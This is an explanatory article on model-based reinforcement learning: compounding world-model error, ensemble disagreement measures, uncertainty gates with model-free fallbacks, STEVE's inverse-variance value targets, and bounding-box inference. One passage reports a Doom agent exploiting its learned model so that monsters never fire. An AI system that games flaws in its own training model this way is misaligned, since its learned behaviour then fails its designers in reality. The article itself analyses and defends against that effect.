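# When a reinforcement learning agent should stop trusting its learned world model: ensemble disagreement and model-free fallbacks

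## Learned models, ensembles and the decision to trust a prediction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below one. Because most of that sum lies in the future, agents usually also train a network, called the critic or value function, to estimate the sum from a state or from a state and an action.

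A model-free agent learns its policy and critic directly from the transitions it has experienced, without predicting what the environment will do next. A model-based agent also trains a world model, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, usually along with the reward. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models* that elsewhere in AI the term now also covers general-purpose simulators, but reinforcement learning mostly keeps the narrow meaning. World models are attractive because they can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced a model-based agent called PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy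 Optimization, two standard model-free algorithms.

A learned world model can be wrong, and the agent then acts on, or learns from, events that would never happen. One proposed safeguard is to train several models, treat disagreement among them as a warning, and respond by falling back on a method that does not use them. How much this protects the agent depends on what the disagreement measures and how the agent responds to it.

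### Planning and imagined experience

An agent can use a world model to plan while it acts. A planner proposes many action sequences, simulates each one in the model, and keeps the sequence with the highest predicted reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a typical recipe: sample 512 sequences of 15 actions, keep the best tenth, draw new candidates around those, and repeat five times. The agent executes only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again from the state it reached, so each new observation corrects the plan a little.

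The other use comes during training. The agent starts from a state in its recorded data, lets its policy choose actions, and feeds the model's predictions back into the model. This produces an imagined rollout, which a model-free algorithm can learn from as if it were real experience. Acting then takes little computation, since the policy needs no search. But the policy also learns any errors in the rollouts, and Bista puts the amount of synthetic data at roughly 5 to 20 transitions for each real one once developers trust the model.

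### How a wrong model misleads

Both uses involve chaining predictions, and errors grow along the chain, a problem called compounding error. Suppose each prediction is off by at most ε, and the model multiplies any error already in its input by a factor L. After H steps the total error can reach ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)), or ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1), which is essentially the bound Bista reports. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.5, the bound is about 0.05 after three steps and 1.1 after ten.

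The bound describes a worst case, and errors in real systems vary. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, compared the effects of the system, the data and the model on simulated and real data, and found that the system's dynamics had the most influence on the error's size and shape. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that prediction errors for simulated robots spiked where the bound suggests a steady climb. A rollout could make one bad prediction and then return to valid states. This is encouraging for filtering predictions step by step, because the large errors occur at distinct steps.

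Planning with a learned model makes its errors more harmful than they would be at random, because optimisation favours plans whose returns the model overestimates. If 500 candidate plans would all earn 100, and the model's estimates of their returns have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the planner will choose a plan with a predicted return of about 130 solely because of the error in its estimate. Training a policy on imagined rollouts also favours overestimated behaviour, but the effect builds up more slowly.

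The best-known case is in *World Models* (2018), where Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in a way that, in some rollouts, kept the model's monsters from ever firing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes the agent extinguishing fireballs already in flight, which the real game does not allow. Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation was that such policies usually visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

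A recent theoretical result suggests that better training alone will not remove the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. If the agent may choose among all policies, including ones that change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable, except when the model ranks all policies correctly or every policy scores the same. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does not always prevent this. The theorem proves that a misleading pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that choosing the worse policy will lose much reward. For a relaxed version of the definition, the paper derives a safe planning horizon.

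*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far a policy's real return can fall short of its predicted return. The bound depends on the length of the rollouts and on the worst mismatch between model and environment in the region where the agent uses the model. A designer can tighten it by shortening the rollouts, as MBPO does by branching a few imagined steps off real states, but short rollouts can lead to short-sighted decisions. The alternative is to use the model only where the mismatch is small. Designers can't measure the mismatch directly because the true dynamics are unknown, so they use ensembles to estimate it.

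### What an ensemble measures

An ensemble is a set of separately trained models of the same environment. Chua and colleagues used five networks, each trained on N transitions drawn at random with replacement from the N they had recorded. Each network's training set therefore left out about 37% of the recorded transitions and repeated some of the others. The networks make similar predictions where data are dense, because the omissions hardly matter there, but their predictions spread out where data are thin, because each network extrapolates differently.

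Each network m outputs a mean prediction μ_m and also a variance, that is, a whole bell curve p_m over possible next states. With M members there are several ways to turn their spread into one number. Bista uses the variance of the members' means around their average μ̄:

$$u_{\mathrm{var}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert \mu_m(s,a)-\bar{\mu}(s,a)\rVert^2$$

Lu and colleagues also test the largest distance between any two members:

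$$u_{\max}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\lVert \mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\rVert$$

Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a measure that compares whole distributions. It takes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they separate, from each member to the equal mixture p̄ of all of them, and averages:

$$u_{\mathrm{KL}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_m(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\Vert\,\bar{p}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

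Distances between means ignore how much noise the members predict, while a divergence takes it into account. If two members' means differ by 0.1, the divergence from one to the other is 50 when both predict noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, but 0.005 when both predict a standard deviation of 1. The largest pairwise distance tends to rise as the ensemble grows, because more members give more chances of an extreme pair. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble variance and standard deviation varied much less with ensemble size, so a threshold tuned on either of them for five models is more likely to still work for ten.

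The formulas rest on a distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as a wheel slipping on gravel, and remains however much data the agent collects. In the scheme of Chua and colleagues, each network's predicted variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between networks captures epistemic uncertainty. A safeguard should respond mostly to epistemic uncertainty, because a model that correctly predicts a spread of outcomes on gravel is working as intended.

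In practice, methods do not always separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The "ensemble variance" of Lu and colleagues, for example, adds the average predicted variance to the variance of the means. In theory, disagreement is the better measure of ignorance, and Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs. However, *MOPO* (2020), a method that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward in imagined rollouts, found that penalties from predicted variance matched those from disagreement on a standard benchmark and beat them on the paper's out-of-distribution tasks. Both kinds of penalty did much better than none.

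### From a number to a decision

A gate is a rule that uses an uncertainty score to decide whether the agent should use the model as usual, use it less, or not use it. A gate is defined by four things: the signal (the score and what it is computed from), the threshold, the point in the algorithm where the gate acts, and the fallback the agent uses when the gate rejects the model. Papers often focus on the signal, but a poor choice of any of the four can ruin the result.

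A gate can act on the value target, the number towards which the agent trains its critic. The ordinary target is one real reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state. A model lets the agent add several imagined rewards before using the critic's estimate, and a gate can shorten that imagined stretch or give it less weight, with the ordinary target as the fallback. A gate can also act on the training data by discarding imagined transitions or ending a rollout, with real data as the fallback. Frauenknecht and colleagues end a rollout when epistemic uncertainty at a single step crosses one threshold or when accumulated uncertainty crosses another. Finally, a gate can act on the executed action. Murphy describes a cautious version, in which the agent follows a model-based policy only when confident that it is better and otherwise uses a model-free one. The stakes are higher here because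 the agent actually takes the bad action, whereas a bad imagined transition is only one among thousands in a training set.

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Five models predict a robot's speed after the next action: 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. Their standard deviation is 0.014, well under a threshold of 0.1, and the gate lets the agent use the average, 1.00. For another action they predict 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. The average is again 1.00, but the standard deviation is 0.42 and the gate rejects the model. If the true speed turns out to be 1.0, the average was perfectly accurate and the rejection cost something for nothing. (A designer who switches from standard deviation to variance must also square the threshold, to 0.01.)

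If the true speed for the first action is 1.5, the five predictions close to 1.00 still pass the gate, even though the error is 0.5, about 35 times their standard deviation. A threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject the many cases in which the models agree and are right.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changed dynamics

Five models can agree on a wrong prediction if they share a weakness. Frauenknecht and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty as a stand-in for model error, on the assumption that the networks have enough capacity to represent the true dynamics. If all five networks are too simple, they can make the same mistake. The models can also agree on a wrong prediction if the world changes after training. For example, the floor may be more slippery than before, while the robot's position, speed and chosen action still resemble the training data.

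Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for two situations that a gate needs to distinguish. Either the inputs are unfamiliar, meaning the state or action lies far from the training data, or the dynamics have changed, so familiar inputs now lead to different outcomes. Disagreement is suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the formulas above use the state, the action and the trained models, but not the observed outcome. If friction halves while the robot is in a familiar state, the disagreement score does not change. It can rise later if the altered physics takes the robot into unfamiliar states.

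The observed residual, the gap between the prediction and what the agent then sees, does respond at once. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, test a version in which every ensemble member draws several possible next states and the score is the squared distance from the real next state to the nearest draw. In the example, the nearest of the five predictions to 1.5 is 1.02, which gives a residual of 0.23, far above what the models' usual agreement would suggest. Because the residual is available only after the step, it can't be used to prevent the action that produced it, but it can be used to stop the next one.

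A learned model can also be accurate in unfamiliar states. Lu and colleagues measured how far imagined states strayed from the data and how far the model's predictions strayed from the simulator's. The ensemble scores were better at identifying bad predictions than at identifying distant states, and the model made confident, accurate predictions for some states far from the data. A gate that blocked every unfamiliar state would discard those predictions.

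### Scoring the alarm

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The result depends on which cases are labelled bad, and studies differ on this. *DEEDEE* (2025) follows a common protocol: it introduces a change partway through an episode and labels every transition before the change normal and every transition after it out-of-distribution. Lu and colleagues instead label the steps with the largest prediction errors as bad. A step after the change that the model still predicts well is bad under the first labelling but good under the second, so AUROC figures from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

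Some scores also drift upwards during any episode, so they can appear to detect a fault that always comes late. To control for this, Mittag and colleagues compare each score after a fault with a score from the same time step of a clean run in the simulated task LunarLander. One detector that scored high without this control fell to 0.539 with it. Disagreement averaged 0.720 and the observed residual 0.874 across nine kinds of fault, which included both corrupted sensors and altered physics.

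AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, whereas a working gate uses one. The gate's false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at a high percentile of the scores on clean data, which roughly fixes this rate in advance. Even a rate of 1% per step produces an average of five false alarms in a 500-step episode. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a fault to the first alarm. If the detector misses the fault, the benchmark counts the delay up to the end of the episode. A detector that fires constantly has almost no delay, so delay should be judged together with the false-alarm rate.

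Rank correlation shows how consistently higher scores go with larger errors, which is more detail than a yes-or-no label gives. Lu and colleagues computed Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when the two orderings match exactly. For the ensemble standard deviation on half-cheetah, it was 0.82 on data that other policies had collected. They then trained policies in the model without any penalty, picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real returns, and replayed the imagined steps in the true simulator. On these steps, the half-cheetah correlation fell to 0.61, while on Hopper, a one-legged robot, it stayed at 0.79. The half-cheetah drop is concerning because exploited predictions are the most important ones for a gate to catch.

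The rarity of bad predictions also matters. In the same study, when only the worst 1% of errors counted as bad, the standard deviation scored an area under the curve of 0.93, which looks excellent. Its average precision, which summarises how many of the flagged cases are truly bad, was only 0.25. Most good steps score low, but there are so many good steps that the few with high scores can still outnumber the real failures.

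### Why better detection may not raise return

Lu and colleagues found that an uncertainty score can rank model errors well and still work poorly as a reward penalty. In Hopper, the ensemble variance ranked errors in the replayed rollouts about as well as the standard deviation did, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.79. As a penalty, however, the variance never achieved high returns there, although it brought large gains on half-cheetah. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and squaring preserves order but changes proportions. Scores of 0.1 and 0.4 become 0.01 and 0.16, so the larger goes from four times the smaller to 16 times. AUROC and rank correlation depend only on order and don't measure this change, but it does alter the penalized reward used to train the policy. A hard threshold would give the same decisions with either score, provided the designer squared the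 threshold too.

Switching to the model-free policy can also lower the return, even when the detector is right that the model is wrong. Suppose acting on the model in some state yields a return of 60, where a perfect model would yield 100, but the model-free policy yields only 50. A perfect detector of model error then lowers the return by 10 each time it triggers the fallback. This is plausible because the policy may have learned from the same data as the model and have the same gaps.

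Some prediction errors do not matter for the task. Murphy describes objective mismatch, the difference between training a model to predict observations and using it for control. A model of limited capacity that learns from images may predict the background well and a small moving object poorly, because the background fills more pixels. An alarm that treats all prediction errors alike has the same problem. It can go off because of errors in the background, and it can give a low error score to a frame in which only the object the agent has to catch is predicted wrongly.

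## STEVE: value targets that return to the model-free estimate

An agent can avoid reacting to prediction errors that do not matter for the task by measuring disagreement in the value estimates it learns from, instead of in the predicted states. Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018) built the training method STEVE on this idea in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*. For each recorded transition, STEVE computes several versions of the same value target, using zero, one, two or more imagined steps. It gives most of the weight to the versions on which the ensembles agree. The version with no imagined steps is the ordinary model-free target, which serves as the fallback, and the agent moves towards it gradually.

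### The ordinary target and its expansion

Suppose an agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The ordinary target for the value of that action is called the temporal-difference (TD) target:

$$T_0=r+\gamma\,\hat Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Here π is the policy and Q̂ is the critic. If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and the critic estimates the value at s′ as 10, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Only the reward in this target is new information. If the critic is wrong about s′, the target includes 90% of the error, and a distant reward affects the values of earlier states only one step at a time.

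Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, extended this target with a world model. The agent imagines H further steps from s′ under its current policy and consults the critic only at the end. Leaving out a factor for episodes that end early, the target is:

$$T_H=r+\sum_{i=1}^{H}\gamma^{i}\,\hat r_i+\gamma^{H+1}\hat Q\big(\hat s_H,\pi(\hat s_H)\big)$$

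With H = 0, this reduces to the TD target. In the example, suppose the first imagined step brings a reward of 3.2 and leads to a state the critic values at 10. The one-step expansion is then 1 + 2.88 + 8.1, or about 12. If a second imagined step brings a reward of 6.4 and leads to a state valued at 15, the two-step expansion is about 20. The same real transition has three candidate targets, 10, 12 and 20, and the agent has to decide which one to learn from.

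With a perfect model, longer should be better, because discounting shrinks the critic's contribution. Feinberg and colleagues bound the mean squared error (MSE) of the expanded estimate by

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat V_H)\le c_1^2\varepsilon^2+(1+c_2\varepsilon)\,\gamma^{2H}\,\mathrm{MSE}_H(\hat V)$$

where ε bounds the model's root-mean-square state error during the rollout, MSE_H is the critic's error on the states where imagined rollouts end, and c₁ and c₂ depend on how sharply rewards and values change from state to state. If ε is zero, the critic's squared error shrinks by γ^(2H). With γ = 0.99 and ten imagined steps, that factor is 0.82, a modest gain for a single target, though it builds up as better targets train a better critic.

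The bound also depends on the critic's error at the states where imagined rollouts end. A critic trained only on recorded states may be much worse there, even if the model is accurate. On a simulated running robot, Feinberg and colleagues eliminated model error by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, and longer horizons still hurt performance past a certain point. Training the critic on the imagined states as well removed the problem, although each extra step then helped less than the one before.

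Someone must still choose H for each task. Feinberg and colleagues used ten steps for the running robot and a swimmer but only three for a two-legged walker, whose dynamics their network could not fit well enough. A single H for a whole task is crude because the agent then trusts the model equally in states that are common in the training data and states that are absent from it. Feinberg's group suggested that an explicit estimate of model uncertainty could set H automatically, and STEVE does something close to that.

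### How STEVE weights the horizons

STEVE uses three ensembles: M dynamics models, N reward models and L critics. Buckman and colleagues used four of each, gave them different random starting weights, and trained each network on its own random batches from a shared store of experience. For a recorded transition, STEVE calculates the value target as follows.

1. Each dynamics model imagines H steps from the real next state, following the current policy.
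2. For every horizon i from 0 to H, the agent computes the target T_i with every combination of dynamics model, reward model and critic. With four of each, that makes 64 values per horizon.
3. It takes the mean μ_i and the variance σ_i² of those values.
4. It averages the means, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

$$T^{\mathrm{STEVE}}=\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{H}\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{j=0}^{H}1/\sigma_j^2}$$

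The critic then trains on this number instead of the TD target. Using the three candidates from above as the means, we can compare two sets of variances.

| Horizon | Mean target | Variance, reliable model | Weight | Variance, unreliable model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 19% | 4 | 95% |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 76% | 100 | 4% |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 5% | 400 | 1% |
| **Combined target** | | | **12.0** | | **10.2** |

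With the reliable model, the ensembles' estimates vary least after one imagined step, and the resulting target is 12.0. With the unreliable model, the rollout estimates vary widely, so nearly all the weight goes to horizon 0 and the target is 10.2, close to the model-free value. The agent never rejects the model completely, because even an estimate with a variance of 400 gets some weight.

The horizon-0 target uses the real reward and the real next state, so its variance comes entirely from disagreement among the critics. The weight STEVE gives the model therefore depends on how the variance of the model-based targets compares with that of the horizon-0 target. Early in training, when the critics are poorly trained and differ widely, a mediocre model can still get most of the weight. If the critics' variance were 400 and a one-step expansion had a variance of 100, the expansion would get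 80% of the weight between the two. A fixed threshold on the model's disagreement would not adjust for the quality of the fallback.

The inverse-variance rule comes from standard statistics. The expected squared error of a weighted average is its squared bias plus its variance. If the candidates are independent, the variance is Σw_i²σ_i², and the weights that minimise it while adding up to one are proportional to 1/σ_i². Buckman and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the bias because they had no reliable way to estimate it. This omission can cause large errors. Suppose the true value is 10, but all the models make the same mistake and agree closely on 20 at horizon 2. Changing only that variance in the reliable case, from 16 to 0.1, moves the combined target from 12.0 to 19.1. The jump from 12 to 20 between horizons might have been a warning, and other work uses that kind of gap, called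 model-value inconsistency, as a signal, but STEVE uses only the spread within each horizon.

It is also doubtful that the estimates are independent, because the 64 values per horizon come from twelve networks and neighbouring horizons share most of their imagined steps. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), which similarly takes a mean and variance over pairs of dynamics and value networks, states that sharing networks between pairs makes the estimated variance too low.

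### What the 2018 experiments found

Buckman and colleagues first tested STEVE on a chain of 101 states in which the agent can only move forward. Every move gives a reward of -1, except the last, which gives 100. With a perfect model, both STEVE and fixed-horizon expansion learned the values from a fifth of the samples that ordinary TD learning needed. The researchers then made the model jump to a random state 10% of the time. Fixed-horizon expansion diverged, while STEVE still converged, twice as fast as TD learning. This test favoured STEVE, because random jumps send the ensemble's rollouts to different states, which creates disagreement. The error would have been harder to detect if the model had always made the same wrong jump.

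The main experiments used simulated robots, from a swimmer described by 8 numbers to a humanoid described by 376. The model-free baseline was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and the main model-based baseline was DDPG with fixed-horizon expansion. STEVE matched or beat both on every task, and Buckman and colleagues report an order-of-magnitude gain in sample efficiency over model-free baselines. They also report that only STEVE learned much within 5 million frames on the four hardest tasks, three with humanoids and one with a two-legged walker on rough ground. Each learning curve is based on four runs. Despite its extra computation, STEVE also learned faster than DDPG in wall-clock time in a comparison on two humanoid tasks, though it used a second graphics processor to train the model.

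To check that the weighting was responsible, they tried several variants:

- fixed-horizon expansion with ensembles added;
- STEVE's own architecture with equal weights for all horizons;
- weights that decayed with the horizon at a fixed rate;
- a version of STEVE that accounted for correlations between the candidates.

All improved quickly at first and then fell behind plain DDPG. Only STEVE both learned faster than DDPG and finished higher. The result for the last variant is odd because, according to a footnote, leaving the correlations out had slightly reduced performance in early trials. With two runs per variant, it could be noise.

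Buckman and colleagues also tracked how much weight went to targets with at least one imagined step. On most tasks it stayed around 50%. On the swimmer it fell gradually as the critics improved, and on Humanoid-v1, the most complex task, it dropped almost to nothing right away. They read this as evidence that the weighting worked, because the humanoid's dynamics were too hard to learn and the agent stopped using its model of them. That is plausible, but Humanoid-v1 is also one of the tasks where STEVE's advantage was greatest, and an agent that hardly uses its model can't gain much from it after the first stretch of training. Some of the gain may have come from averaging four critics. Testing this would require a variant with four critics and no model, and none of the listed variants fits that description. Longer horizons did make STEVE learn faster on the same task, though, so the model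 probably contributed something early on.

In the previous section's terms, STEVE's signal is the variance of the value target, there is no threshold, the gate acts on the training target, and the fallback is the TD estimate. Buckman and colleagues evaluated this gate by the agents' scores. They did not report an AUROC or rank correlation to show whether targets with higher variance had larger errors. The gate also operates only during training. The trained agent chooses actions using only its policy network, so nothing in STEVE would detect that it had entered an unfamiliar state.

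### How much a better model could add

Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) noted in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* that methods which train on imagined transitions with plain one-step targets had come to outperform value expansion. The usual explanation was compounding model error. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) tested that explanation by using the simulator as the model, which removed the error. The tests covered five continuous-control tasks, with fixed horizons of up to 30 steps and Soft Actor Critic as the base algorithm. Expanding the critic's targets with this perfect model raised final performance by about 20% at most, and horizons beyond five steps added little. A learned model did only slightly worse than the perfect one. On four miniature Atari games, even the perfect model gave no benefit.

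They also compared value expansion with Retrace, a model-free method that builds multi-step targets from recorded experience and corrects for an older policy having chosen the actions. Retrace learned about as fast as value expansion with a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster.

These results put a rough upper limit on what a gate can achieve on these tasks. At best, a gate would let the agent use a flawed model as well as a perfect one, and a perfect model gave a gain of 20% or less. The remaining benefit is protection against a bad model, which helps a lot compared with using a fixed horizon but much less compared with leaving the model out. The figures do not refute STEVE's, because Palenicek and colleagues did not test a humanoid or STEVE's adaptive weights. But they found the same pattern with DDPG, the algorithm STEVE was built on, which makes the role of the four critics look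 more important.

Some methods still use inverse-variance weights. *WIMLE* (2026) applies them to single transitions and proves that, for a critic linear in its features, they give the most precise linear unbiased estimate. The proof therefore leaves out bias, as STEVE's derivation does. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) instead multiplies a learned trust score along each imagined trajectory and reweights the returns by the product.

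*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) follows STEVE most closely, with two changes that matter for a gate. Its horizons begin at one imagined step, so there is no purely model-free target to return to. It also passes the inverse variances through a softmax, which exponentiates them before normalising. This is meant to favour reliable horizons more strongly, and it does when variances are well below one, but when they are large it favours reliable horizons less strongly than STEVE does. For the unreliable model in the table, the inverse variances are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0025, whose exponentials are all close to one. The weights are therefore 39%, 31% and 30%, and the combined target is about 13.7 instead of 10.2. Multiplying every reward by ten would flatten these weights further but leave STEVE's original weights unchanged.

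On a simulated walker, the full method reached a return of 5,546, against 4,556 with one-step targets and 1,998 with a single dynamics model. The method uses ensemble disagreement to guide exploration as well as to compute value targets, and removing the ensemble removes both uses, so the single-model result doesn't show how much the ensemble helps through the targets alone.

### When the members share a mistake

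STEVE's formula relies on ensemble members disagreeing when the model is wrong. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) challenges that assumption, which is the most serious objection to the method. The paper separates errors caused by parameter uncertainty from those caused by model inadequacy. Parameter uncertainty is the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from too little data, and ensembles are good at exposing it. Model inadequacy arises when the network is too simple for the task. More data then makes the members more alike, because they all approach the same best available fit, which is still wrong.

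They tested this on Acrobot, a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed point. The agent applies torque at one joint to swing the tip up to a target height. They added fixed-horizon value expansion to DQN, a model-free algorithm that learns the value of each available action, and varied only the size of the world model, a network with one hidden layer of 128, 64, 16 or 4 units. The two larger models could speed up learning, but the two smaller ones damaged it so badly that the agent would have done far better with no model.

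The remedy that Abbas and colleagues propose is heteroscedastic regression, which means training a network to predict how large its error will be for each input as well as the outcome. The network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\big(y-\mu(x)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x)$$

A large variance shrinks the first term and raises the second. For a given squared error e², their sum is smallest when σ² = e². If the network keeps missing by 0.5 in some region, its predicted variance there will settle near 0.25, whether the misses come from random noise or from a network with too few units. Predicted variance normally represents aleatoric uncertainty, but Acrobot is deterministic, so any variance the network learns there comes from its own failure to fit.

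Abbas and colleagues showed the difference on a small regression problem. They trained networks on the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), with plenty of data between −1 and 2. Networks with three hidden layers fitted the curve, and an ensemble of them disagreed outside that range, as it should. Smaller networks missed the faster wiggles inside the range. Ensembles, dropout and the other standard measures of parameter uncertainty did not reliably reveal these errors, but the learned variance was large where they occurred.

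To use this in an agent, they add up the predicted variances σ_i² along a rollout and give the h-step target a weight

$$w_h\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sigma_i^2\Big)$$

The temperature τ controls how much uncertainty reduces a target's weight. At the paper's value of 0.1, an extra 0.1 of accumulated variance cuts the weight to 37% of what it would have been, and an extra 0.5 cuts it below 1%. Unlike STEVE's rule, this one requires tuning τ to the scale of the state variables.

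On Acrobot, the selective agent reached DQN's final performance with less data even when its model had only 4 or 16 hidden units, sizes at which indiscriminate expansion had ruined learning. Selective expansion also helped with larger models, perhaps because even they make many bad predictions early in training. The average rollout length rose with model size, as it should. Abbas and colleagues also tried ordinary expansion with the new loss function, but the loss alone did not fix it, so the benefit came from using the model selectively.

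When the variance of an ensemble replaced the learned variance, the agent did about as well at first. Later in training its performance consistently collapsed, presumably because the ensemble members had converged on similar wrong predictions. This failure is disturbing because the disagreement that should warn the agent fades as it gains experience and relies more on the model.

Unlike STEVE, the ensemble agent measured disagreement over states instead of values and used exponential weights. But the same argument applies to STEVE. If all the dynamics models predict the same wrong state, every rollout ends there, and the only disagreement left at that horizon comes from the reward models and critics. These have no particular reason to disagree about a wrong state if it looks ordinary.

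It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Abbas and colleagues chose four hidden units to produce the problem, and they accept that networks of reasonable size can represent Acrobot. They argue that large networks will have the same problem in harder environments. Feinberg and colleagues had trouble with the walker when using eight layers of 128 units, which suggests that the problem can occur in networks of more ordinary size.

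Learned variance can't replace an ensemble either, because its values on unfamiliar inputs are arbitrary, as Chua and colleagues warned. In a final experiment, Abbas and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 four-unit networks, each with its own predicted variance, and tracked how well each signal correlated with the true squared error. Over time, the ensemble's variance became less informative and the learned variance became more informative. A combined measure, the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means, correlated best throughout. This supports combining the two, but the evidence is correlation with error, not an agent's return. Lu and colleagues found that a score can rank errors well and still work poorly as a penalty, so the better correlation may not lead to a higher return.

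### Bounding the target instead of estimating its variance

Summing predicted variances over state variables flags uncertainty even when it does not affect value, a problem that STEVE avoids. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) also detects model inadequacy from the spread of the model's own predictions, but measures that spread over value targets.

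The Go-Right task is designed to separate the possible measures. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor, with a prize ten steps to the right. Each step right gives a reward of -1, and each step left gives 0. A status light cycles through three brightness levels, and the agent wins the prize only if it enters the last position when the light is at its brightest. Two prize lights then come on together, and moving right gives a reward of 3 per step for as long as the agent stays there. The task is deterministic, but the next brightness depends on the last *two* levels, and the world model receives only the current one. The light therefore appears random given the model's input, however much data the model is trained on.

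A model that predicts averages does badly here. When the agent enters the last position, the model predicts a brightness of one third for each prize light, a value that never occurs. The critic's lookup table treats anything below one half as off, so the agent never wins in imagined rollouts. With five-step targets, it never learns to go right. Shortening the rollout, the most common defence against model error, does not help in this task. Learning still fails with a single imagined step, although Q-learning, the basic model-free method, finds a good policy.

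Talvitie and colleagues compare three families of uncertainty measure, using each in an exponential weighting like the one above. The TD target always has zero uncertainty, so a low temperature returns the agent to Q-learning.

**One-step measures** add up the predicted variance, or the predicted range, of every state variable along the rollout. The status light is always uncertain and usually irrelevant, so these measures are high nearly everywhere. The agent therefore rarely uses the model, which protects it from model errors but leaves it doing no better than Q-learning.

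**Monte Carlo measures** sample 10 or 40 rollouts from a model that outputs probabilities, compute a target from each, and take the variance or range of those targets. This works in Go-Right because a flickering light that does not change the value no longer adds to the measured uncertainty. The range works better than the variance.

**Bounding-box inference** tracks the lowest and highest value of each state variable instead of sampling. These bounds form a box. The agent starts from the real next state, where the lowest and highest values are equal. The model takes a box and returns a new one containing every next state possible under the model, along with bounds on the reward. The critic returns each action's lowest and highest value within the box, and the agent keeps every action that could be the best somewhere in the box. If three actions have value ranges of 5 to 9, 6 to 7 and 1 to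 4, the best guaranteed value is 6, so the agent drops the third action, which can reach only 4. After repeating this for each step, the agent has a lower and an upper bound on the target, and the distance between them is the uncertainty.

A variant with ten prize lights instead of two shows why bounds are preferable. The task is as easy as before, but the model treats the lights as independent, each with a one-in-three chance of coming on, so its predicted probability p that the agent wins on entry falls from 1/9 to 1/59,049. If a simplified target is higher by d when the agent wins, its variance is p(1 − p)d², which drops from about 0.1d² to 0.00002d². By this measure the model's uncertainty almost disappears, though its accuracy has not improved. Estimating the range from samples fails for a related reason. The true range is d in both cases, but forty samples include at least one win 99%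 of the time when p is 1/9 and less than 0.1% of the time when p is 1/59,049.

Talvitie and colleagues call this kind of inference "distribution insensitive" because the measure depends on which outcomes are possible under the model, not on the probabilities the model assigns them. An inadequate model's probabilities can be badly wrong, so a measure built on them can be wrong while indicating high confidence. The drawback of ignoring probabilities is that the measure can be too cautious. The box lets every variable reach its extreme independently, including in combinations that never occur, so the bounds can be much too wide.

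The ten-light task gave the following results with a hand-written model and with two kinds of learned model.

| World model | Variance of sampled targets | Range of sampled targets | Bounding box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Worse than Q-learning | Worse than Q-learning, but with 40 samples better than the variance | Unaffected by the extra lights |
| Regression trees | Failed catastrophically | Failed catastrophically | Better than Q-learning |
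| Neural networks | Did not fail | Did not fail | Better than Q-learning, by a smaller margin |

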